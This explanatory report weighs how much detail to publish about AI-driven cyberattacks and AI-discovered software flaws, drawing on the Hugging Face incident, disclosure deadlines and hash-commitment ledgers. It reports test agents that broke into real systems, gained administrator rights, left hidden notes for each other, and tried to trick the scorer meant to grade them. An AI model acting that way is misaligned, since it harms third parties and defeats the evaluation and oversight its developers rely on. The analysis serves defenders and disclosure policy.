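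Until recently, the main obstacle for many attackers was writing the exploit. As models make exploits easier to write, more of the remaining work is finding targets and staying unnoticed, and test transcripts may help less with those tasks. In the Heron example, the tester had already chosen the freight company as the target. If the simulated network lacked active defenders, as AISI's did in the Mythos Preview test, Heron would have had no need to avoid detection. A beginner who copied its steps on a real network could then set off alarms that the test didn't include.

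## What do defenders lose when details are withheld?

When a company withholds an attack record to keep it from criminals, defenders also lose useful information, and sometimes the criminals lose very little. The information defenders need depends on their job. A software maker's customers want to know whether someone has already broken in, while security companies want the traces an attack leaves so their products can recognise the next one.

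### When does publication help defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a framework for deciding whether publishing research will help attackers or defenders more. The paper followed an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments held for software flaws but might fail for AI research.

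One way to apply the framework is to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full record of the Artifactory break-in on 6 July. That day, it told JFrog about the flaw that had let OpenAI's agents become administrators. JFrog announced a fix three weeks later.

Some attackers might have gained nothing from the details, because they could have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from other attackers. OpenAI's agents found it without help, so an attacker with a comparable model could perhaps have done the same, but few attackers had such a model in July.

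Researchers often add that somebody else will publish the same thing soon, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments, since everyone in a field could use them to justify publishing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Amazon's threshold, by contrast, counts only help beyond what is already public. That approach suits an accidental leak, where the question is how much one file adds. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach suits an institute writing a rule for its transcripts, because the rule covers hundreds of files, which together could help an attacker far more than any one of them.

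Attackers also have to understand the research and know how to apply it. The Artifactory record would have contained most of what they needed, but they would first have needed an ordinary login, which the flaw turned into an administrator's. Information written for defenders can also help attackers. For example, an attacker can learn from a published detection rule which behaviour to avoid.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". A finished exploit extends the zone down to people with almost no skill, and an insight that only a few experts could have reached extends it up to more skilled people. AI models probably shift the whole zone down, because they help weak attackers use a published description of a flaw and help stronger ones find the flaw without it.

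The record was valuable to JFrog, which had not known about the flaw. Publishing it would have added few people able to write the patch, because JFrog maintains the product. The loss to defenders also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. JFrog could update its cloud service itself, but customers who ran their own copies of Artifactory had to install the new version.

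Distributing a fix can be the hardest part of defending against an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

In the Artifactory case, the framework favours telling JFrog at once and telling customers as soon as they could install a fix. Publishing everything on 6 July would mainly have helped attackers. The same record also showed that agents had been leaving each other notes in shared storage. A patch can't fix that, but any AI developer can check its own storage for such notes, and criminals gain almost nothing from knowing about them. OpenAI could have published this finding on the first day without revealing the flaw.

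Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of release, from general findings to code and ready-made tools. They considered software flaws relatively safe to disclose because makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. That argument is weaker now that attackers sometimes need only hours to exploit a flaw, so it matters more that the patch comes before disclosure. Their framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as letting outsiders hold a laboratory to account. Shevlane and Dafoe say it should be only one part of a decision about publishing.

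### Four accounts of one incident

The companies and researchers involved in the Hugging Face incident published very different amounts of detail, so it is possible to compare what readers could do with each account. The comparison is rough because these companies and researchers saw different parts of the incident and wrote for different readers.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) was the least detailed of the four documents. Hugging Face published a technical timeline at about the same time, in late July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a report, and the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research released a joint one. Forlini (2026) compared the three longer documents in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

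| Account | What it contains | What readers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog's notice | Advice to upgrade, with no technical description of the flaws | Install the fixed version |
| Hugging Face's timeline | Each stage of the attack, with code and evidence from the company's systems | Look for similar weaknesses and choose detection rules |
| OpenAI's report | 37 pages, almost all text, without code or the prompt given to the agents | Learn which warnings OpenAI missed and what kinds of flaw the agents used |
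| METR and Redwood's analysis | 91 pages based on about 1,300 transcripts, with short extracts | Learn what the agents were trying to achieve |

#### Hugging Face's evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, had already given users the most urgent advice, which was to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Users could do both without knowing how the agents got in.

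The later timeline was more useful to professionals. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed and wrote that it doubles as a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". Criminals could learn from it too. Hugging Face closed the two routes the agents had used, so the main danger was to other companies with similar weaknesses.

Elastic, a security software company, used the public details to match each stage of the attack to detection rules its customers could turn on. It advised them to focus on outcomes that stay the same when an agent varies its methods, such as collecting login credentials and using them from an unfamiliar place. The evidence also contained signs that the intruder was an AI agent, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded, following skilled moves with malformed commands, and leaving encryption keys behind.

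Most of these rules already existed, and Elastic called the attack path familiar, so a security team might have been able to choose many of them from a short summary. The signs of an AI agent are harder to get from a summary because they come from comparing individual commands. Elastic was also promoting its own products. It didn't claim that the rules would catch every variant or a harness built to evade them, and it gave no example of a rule stopping a later attack.

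Small details in the logs also changed how people understood the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests that it was exploring what it could do while avoiding damage, at least in that part of the attack. A summary that listed only what the agents had stolen would have left this out.

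#### What the transcripts added

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did, but the best evidence of why they did it was in OpenAI's transcripts. These included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test. Many people had assumed that they broke into Hugging Face to steal those answers.

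The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They thought it would read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way, so they wanted to trick it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

A developer who believed the first explanation might just hide the answers better, which would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face. The transcripts suggest that testers also need to protect the scorer and the logs, and to remove impossible tasks. Nobody could have learned this reliably from what Hugging Face could see of the attack.

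OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's. It left out the agents' messages that staff had shown in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes a slide from that talk with one agent's surprised reaction to discovering it had administrator rights.

The report also omitted the task prompt. According to METR, the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Without the exact wording, readers can't check whether the prompt encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences, or whether OpenAI had changed the test's standard template.

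### Customers who could not judge their risk

In its notice, JFrog told customers who ran their own copies of Artifactory to upgrade. It didn't explain there how severe the flaws were, what an attacker would need to exploit them, or how customers could tell whether someone already had. JFrog also declined to give a journalist these details. Willison counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the new version's release notes, but JFrog didn't identify in its notice which ones the agents had used.

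A company needs such details to decide how quickly to act. Suppose one company gives Artifactory logins to five trusted employees and another gives them to hundreds of contractors. A flaw that gives ordinary users administrator access is much more urgent for the second company, which might shut the system down that night to upgrade it. The first could reasonably wait for the weekend. With only JFrog's notice, the two companies would have had no reason to act differently from each other.

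JFrog argued that speed of repair now matters most in security. Customers who upgrade immediately have less need for the details, but many can't upgrade that quickly, and an upgrade doesn't reveal whether an intruder got in earlier.

OpenAI disclosed some of the missing details. At Black Hat, nine days after the notice, its staff explained that one flaw had let the agents run code on the server and another had given them administrator rights. The August report added that the agents had started with ordinary shared credentials. JFrog's customers therefore learned more about the risk to their own systems from OpenAI, itself a customer, than from JFrog's notice.

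A software maker can provide much of this information in a sentence. For example, JFrog's advisories page lists a critical Artifactory flaw with its severity, the affected versions and the likely effect, which is administrative access. Once the patch is out, such a sentence gives an attacker little extra help.

Irregular, the testing contractor, left a more basic question unanswered. An error in its testing environment had let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach the real internet. Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised real organisations in three incidents. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

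The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular would not say whether the error had affected other clients. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and there were "no current open issues", but declined to explain what counted as an issue. The company also promised a white paper on how to contain such tests.

The white paper could help other testers avoid the error. It wouldn't help an organisation that a model had already broken into, since that organisation may not know to check its logs. Irregular may have warned everyone affected in private, but the public can't tell.

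### Does secrecy protect the public or the company?

One way to test a reason for secrecy is to ask what an attacker could do with the withheld details. If they would help an attacker very little, withholding them mostly protects the company, though the company may still have a legitimate interest in doing so.

A working exploit easily passes this test while customers are still installing the patch. The severity of a flaw doesn't pass, because attackers can learn more from the patch. The number of clients that Irregular's error affected doesn't pass either, because a criminal can't use it to break into anything.

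Irregular withheld details because it was still investigating, and waiting can protect the public from false information. METR and Redwood had to correct how they read some evidence between visits to OpenAI, and the early explanation of the agents' motive was misleading. But a company can publish what it has confirmed and mark the rest as uncertain. It can also say when it expects to finish, since an investigation with no end date can keep a fact private indefinitely.

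OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR and Redwood to publishing thirty direct extracts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The limit mainly protects OpenAI from competitors, who could learn from the reasoning how it trains its models. The reviewers paraphrased some of the other extracts, so the public still got part of their content, but readers can't check a paraphrase against the original.

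METR also left out the names of some outside services that earlier accounts hadn't connected with the incident. This could protect those services, especially any that hadn't yet fixed their weaknesses. Once a service has fixed them, its customers have a stronger claim to know.

OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out the prompt and did not answer Forlini's question about it. Standard templates for the test already exist, so a prompt that followed one closely would give an attacker little new. Publishing the prompt could embarrass OpenAI if the wording was careless.

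Safeguards on AI models can also keep information from defenders. According to Elastic, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material, so Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents. METR and Redwood ran into similar filters, even though they were working inside OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A small company investigating a break-in would find it harder to get an exception, and its attackers could be using an open-weight model with no filters.

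### The case for studying attacks

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue from the economics of crime that defenders should create many more attack records. In their account, skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets or reused the same simple attack everywhere. AI agents can tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets, and a criminal who pays almost nothing per attempt can make a profit even if most attempts fail.

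Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers cannot prevent this with safeguards, because attackers can remove them from open-weight models or train models of their own. They conclude that defenders should train agents to attack copies of real systems, then repair the weaknesses those agents find before criminals exploit them. Secrecy already hinders this work. Records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems.

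Zhuo and colleagues would not publish everything, however. They would rate each attacking agent by its ability and restrict it accordingly, keep it in closely audited cyber ranges, and log every tool it uses. Developers would turn the results into patches, tests and separate defensive agents that they could safely release.

They acknowledge that such research raises concerns about misuse and leakage, and that keeping expert-level agents in responsible hands would be a significant challenge. Their own argument makes the problem look worse. When criticising existing safeguards, they point out that "even gated models can leak", yet their plan depends on restricting access to even more dangerous ones. They also describe how easily a team could turn detailed cyber range logs into material for training new attackers, and anyone who stole those logs could do the same.

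The public patches and tests would also reveal something about the flaws, but withholding them would leave the software vulnerable. The leakage is therefore a reason to release them quickly and together. This leakage is a weaker argument for avoiding the research, since criminals with capable models can do their own research.

The case for studying attacks is stronger than the case for publishing full records of them. A software maker can repair a flaw if a tester sends it the details privately. But other researchers need more than the patch to check the tester's conclusions or find out why an agent behaved as it did.

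### Full records for a few, a summary for everyone

Tiered disclosure gives each group the detail it needs. In the Heron example, the institute would publish the score and the kind of attack. The maker of the file-transfer server would receive the exploit and a description of the flaw. Its customers would receive a list of the affected versions and the signs of a break-in. Vetted researchers could read the full transcripts.

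METR and Redwood's investigation is a real example of the top tier. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

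Working on site probably reduced the risk of a leak, because the three researchers didn't need to take a thousand transcripts back to their offices. But a short visit limits what reviewers can check. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reported that they made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The reviewers also couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

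The weakness of tiered disclosure is that everyone else has to trust the reviewers, and the company often decides what the reviewers can do. OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could investigate. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and the later attack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

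METR was unusually open about these limits. It stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR stood by its findings and praised OpenAI for sharing so much. Readers can use this information to judge the report, but it doesn't replace access to the evidence.

Developers could make the arrangement more trustworthy by letting someone else choose the reviewers and by giving the reviewers the right to ask for more records. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. METR would also like investigators to be able to retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether its behaviour changes. This would cost far more than reading transcripts and require much deeper access to the company.

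Reviewers can also publish checks that readers can follow without seeing the records. METR and Redwood picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and searched the transcripts they had for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both.

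## How can flaws found by a model be reported before they are fixed?

A team that finds a new flaw can tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once a patch is released or a deadline passes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and they developed it when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person weeks. AI models now find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. Until a patch exists, each report is an attack record that someone has to keep secret.

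### From a finding to a published report

Anthropic follows the usual steps when it reports flaws in open-source software. After a model finds a possible flaw, a security firm or Anthropic's staff reproduce it, judge its severity and check that nobody has already fixed it. Anthropic then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, with a suggested patch if it has one. The maintainer confirms the flaw, releases a patch and may publish an advisory. Anthropic publishes the full technical details once users have had time to update.

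In May 2026, Anthropic described the industry's convention as disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker fixes it sooner. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal their findings no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting them. So the details of a flaw patched on day 20 come out around day 65, while those of a flaw patched on day 90 can stay private until day 135.

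In November, two major finders of flaws shortened their disclosure timetables. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets shorter deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, now publishes on a fixed date whether or not the maker has released a patch.

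| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a patch | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Wait after a patch | 45 days | 30 days | No separate wait |
| Flaws that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible than they appear in the table. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

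Anthropic's policy is also confusing about when details will be published after a patch. Anthropic promises to share details at the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but also to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". In June, VulnCheck criticised an earlier version of the policy for contradicting itself. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short description first and the full analysis later.

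### Proving possession without revealing the flaw

While reports are private, outsiders can't check a developer's claim to have found thousands of flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this problem in April and published hash commitments for some of the flaws they couldn't describe.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string or create a second document that matches it. A developer can therefore publish the string before the flaw is patched and the document afterward. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the published string.

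Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these commitments. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each one is the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured file. The file contains the project's name, the location of the flaw, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic puts the fields in a fixed order and removes unnecessary spaces, because a single extra space would change the hash.

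At first, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project and the kind of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

#### Why a short text needs padding

A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess the text. Suppose the institute that tested Heron, the invented model from earlier, published the hash of a single line naming a product, a source file and a type of flaw. With 1,000 likely products, 10,000 files in each and 30 types of flaw, there are 300 million possible lines. A computer that hashes a million lines a second could try them all in five minutes, and an attacker would learn from the match where to look.

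The institute can prevent this by adding a long random string to the line before hashing it. If *m* is the line, *r* is the random string and *H* is the hash function, the institute publishes *H*(*r*, *m*) and keeps both *r* and *m* secret until the patch is out. A 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

Anthropic doesn't list random padding among the fields in its files. A full report probably doesn't need any, since an attacker would have to guess the whole description and every reproduction step word for word. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, so a report with few details would be easier to guess, and padding would be an easy precaution against that.

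#### What a commitment proves

A matching hash proves that the developer had that exact document by the time the hash became public. The ledger's "date committed" is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. Independent proof of the date requires a dated copy of the ledger from someone other than Anthropic.

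The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe, since a developer can also hash a mistaken report. A dishonest developer could also commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic makes this harder by promising never to remove a hash, so withdrawn findings stay in the ledger. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and date and can't find out what was wrong.

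The ledger also leaves out most of the findings. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, while the dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic adds only findings it has reported or plans to report.

### The patching backlog

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

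Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because many reports were still well within the 90-day period. It also said it may have missed some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. It acknowledged, too, that it was adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Checking reports takes time. During one search of Firefox, by the time Anthropic staff had validated one flaw and reported it to Mozilla, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged them to send the rest in bulk without validating each one.

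The backlog was much larger by November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figure of 14% covered only serious flaws, so the two percentages don't show whether maintainers had become slower.

#### VulnCheck's review

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, gives a more critical account of the same ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and was still preparing to report 193. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings, but the number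 marked as fixed rose by 15.

VulnCheck's figure of 217 and Anthropic's figure of 629 differ because they were counted differently. VulnCheck used the "fixed" label in the ledger, while Anthropic included every flaw with a released patch, even if the maintainer never replied (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's figure is a better measure of how many flaws have patches. Neither figure covers patches that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products after using Mythos Preview.

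The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, so the rise mostly shows that its models had reported the same flaws more than once. VulnCheck also seems to have misread this rise, taking it as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic says separately that outsiders are rediscovering flaws more often, but gives no figures.

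VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but they reviewed only about a sixth of all findings, and the rate doesn't apply to reports they didn't review.

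Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public because it was receiving so many. Attackers can read those reports as soon as the maintainers can. This is reasonable for minor flaws, but a reporter who underestimates a flaw's severity could reveal a dangerous one to attackers.

### Why the backlog is a target

A private collection of unfixed flaws could be very useful to a thief. By November, Anthropic had reported about 4,460 findings for which it knew of no patch. Some are false alarms, but an attacker would need only a few that affect widely used software. The full reports give each flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, which would help a thief with a capable model write exploits. The public hashes don't add to this danger as long as nobody can guess the reports' contents.

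Attackers have stolen reports of unfixed flaws before. In September 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had got into its private bug tracker through an account whose owner had reused a password from another site. The intruder had read reports of 53 severe flaws, ten of them unpatched at the time. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users.

Anthropic's reports are also spread across several organisations. A security firm may have one copy and the maintainer another, and a volunteer project may have no security staff. A developer can limit the damage from a theft by giving each firm only the findings it is checking, keeping working exploits separate from the reports, and deleting each exploit once the maintainer no longer needs it. Reporting confirmed flaws sooner lets maintainers start on patches earlier, but it creates more copies.

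Deadlines are meant to keep old reports from piling up. In June, VulnCheck identified ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. A shorter deadline won't do much if Anthropic doesn't enforce it.

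### How much does waiting after a patch protect?

Suppose 100,000 systems run a vulnerable program when its maker releases a patch, and half of those still exposed install it every 14 days. After *t* days, the number still exposed is:

100,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/14)

The table compares this with a faster rollout, in which half of the remaining systems update every seven days.

| Days after the patch | Exposed, half update every 14 days | Exposed, half update every 7 days |
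|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 61,000 | 37,200 |
| 30 | 22,600 | 5,100 |
| 45 | 10,800 | 1,200 |

With the slower rollout, about 10,800 systems are still exposed if the details are published on day 45. That would be a big improvement over publishing on the first day if attackers had to wait for the details. But if attackers can work out the exploit from the patch by day 10, about 61,000 systems are still exposed at that point, and keeping the details secret for another 35 days does little to stop them.

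A faster rollout of the fix helps against every attacker. To cut the number of systems exposed on day 10 to 10,800, the number not yet updated would have to halve roughly every three days. That pace is hard for a hospital that tests each update before installing it, but easier for a browser that updates automatically.

The delay still protects against attackers who can't build an exploit from a patch. Publishing the details on day 45 instead of day 10 leaves them about 50,000 fewer potential targets. Cutting the wait from 45 days to 30, as Anthropic plans to do, would leave about 11,800 more systems exposed to these attackers when the details come out, but defenders would get the full analysis 15 days sooner and could use it to look for break-ins.

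Real rollouts are less regular than this. Some owners never update, so even a very long delay won't bring the number exposed to zero. Attackers may also see an open-source fix before day 0, as they could with Firefox.

### Shorter or longer deadlines?

Project Zero used to give users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Silvanovich writes that this wait is "no longer meaningful" because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She adds that the wait can create a false sense of secrecy. Her view may be slightly overstated while many criminals still lack a capable model.

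Under Project Zero's new rule, how long users have to install a patch before the flaw is published depends on how quickly the maker releases it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, which leaves users 43 days before publication on day 90. A patch released on day 90 leaves them none. At the slower rollout rate in the worked example, about 11,900 of the 100,000 systems would still be exposed at publication in the first case, and all of them in the second. The rule gives makers a strong reason to release patches early, but their customers bear the risk if they don't.

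The main argument for a shorter deadline is that someone else may find the flaw during the wait. If the chance of an attacker finding it independently were 0.5% each day (an invented figure), the chance within 90 days would be 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36%, compared with 14% within 30 days. The risk will grow as more attackers use capable models.

This argument works only if the shorter deadline makes the patch arrive sooner. If the maker still needs 90 days, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker and leaves users without a patch for another 60 days. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because software makers raised this concern. They also warned that staff might fix flaws that have a deadline before more dangerous flaws that don't, or stop trying if the deadline seemed impossible.

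Some fixes can't be rushed. Operators of power or water systems may have to schedule a shutdown to install an update, and many companies may have to change their products together to fix a flaw in an internet standard. Anthropic plans to agree on longer timetables in such cases. Project Zero also allows exceptions, but has granted only five in 12 years, including ones for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors.

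The two organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives makers 15 more days for less serious flaws and usually accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer could gain time by rating a flaw lower. Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

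A short deadline makes the most sense for software that updates itself and has paid staff to write the patch. A volunteer project with dozens of reports waiting may need more time or help with the patches. Anthropic suggests patches and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports. Its new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those.

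### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure is much harder when the flaw is in mathematics that many products share. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

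No single maker can patch such a weakness. The companies advise moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. They say the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for it. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. If they had published the methods after 90 days, almost everyone who relied on the weak algorithms would still have been exposed.

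Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings that posed no danger to systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Other cryptographers could study those attacks.

The secrecy in December protects the methods and makes it harder for attackers to know where to look. It can't hide that weaknesses exist, and knowing this may encourage rivals to search for them. The companies also narrowed the search a little by ruling out the post-quantum standards as a place to look, but defenders needed to know which replacement was safe.

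Outsiders can't check how practical the attacks are, whether the two companies found the same weakness, or how long they waited before telling the government. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. This makes exaggeration less likely, but independent cryptographers still can't examine the evidence.

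The US government's warnings were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, issued a statement finding no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The Rupture Brief also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin uses to check that an owner has authorised a payment.

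An organisation can follow the advice to switch without knowing which algorithm is weak. But a bank that can't replace everything at once has to decide which systems to move first, and knowing which algorithm is weak might change that order.

Telling the US government first also carries a risk. The NSA helps protect American networks but spies on foreign ones, so it has a reason to use a weakness as well as to fix it. It apparently lost control of the EternalBlue exploit before attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack. Foreign governments and companies have no way to check how US officials use the findings or how well they guard them.

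The companies could make their account easier to check later by publishing a hash of their findings, with random padding, as Anthropic does for software flaws. SHA-3 is probably safe to use for this, since the post-quantum standards rely on it. A hash published now would prove that the companies had the document in December, but not when they found the weaknesses. The joint statement includes no hash and no date for publishing the findings.

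## What do research papers release, and what should they hold back?

When someone privately reports a software flaw, the maker can patch it, but no similar fix exists for an AI agent that attacks computer systems. Many research papers present such an agent and reveal no new flaw. If the researchers publish its code, anyone can use the agent against a target of their choice. It may become more dangerous after publication, because users can connect it to newer models.

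Researchers have good reasons to publish code and prompts, since other people can then rerun the experiment, find mistakes and build on the work. If a paper holds everything back, readers have to take its results on trust.

### An audit of 54 papers

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025, updated 2026) audited 54 papers to examine how researchers handle the risk that someone will misuse their hacking agents. Happe and Cito, both at TU Wien, build such agents themselves and co-wrote five of the papers.

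Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, in June 2026 and kept 35 of the 215 papers they found. Scopus misses many preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review, so they also screened 186 papers that cited either of two influential early studies and added 19 of them. To be included, a paper had to present, as its main contribution, an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out the attacks, and it had to report a test of that agent.

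They then scored every paper on eleven points drawn from conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe scored the papers first and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models scored the same papers as a check, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the audit looked for | What it found in the 54 papers |
|---|---|
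| Ethics statement | 37% had a separate section, and 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| People affected | 56% named at least two groups and how they benefit, and 44% named one |
| Benefits against harms | 7% weighed them and justified a decision, and 37% only listed both |
| Risk of misuse | 35% gave a concrete example, and 22% only mentioned the risk |
| Effect of future models | 4% considered greater harm, and 13% only better performance |
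| Safety of the experiment | 33% described several protections, and 57% described one |
| Ethics review | One paper mentioned a review, and nine others may have needed one |
| New software flaws | One paper reported finding any, and its researchers told the makers |
| Bypassed safeguards | 17% got around a model's safeguards, and 6% chose a model with weaker ones |
| Release | 39% released code, 11% printed attack prompts without the full code, 7% withheld or restricted code for security, and 43% gave no information |
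| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers, and 24% gave general advice |

Researchers acknowledged the risk of misuse in 57% of the papers but described a concrete step against it in only 15%. Happe and Cito counted four kinds of step: reporting a new flaw to the vendor, reporting a bypass of a model's safeguards to its developer, restricting the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general advice such as removing unused software also counts, the share rises to 33%. Almost half of the 31 papers that acknowledged the risk described no countermeasure of any kind.

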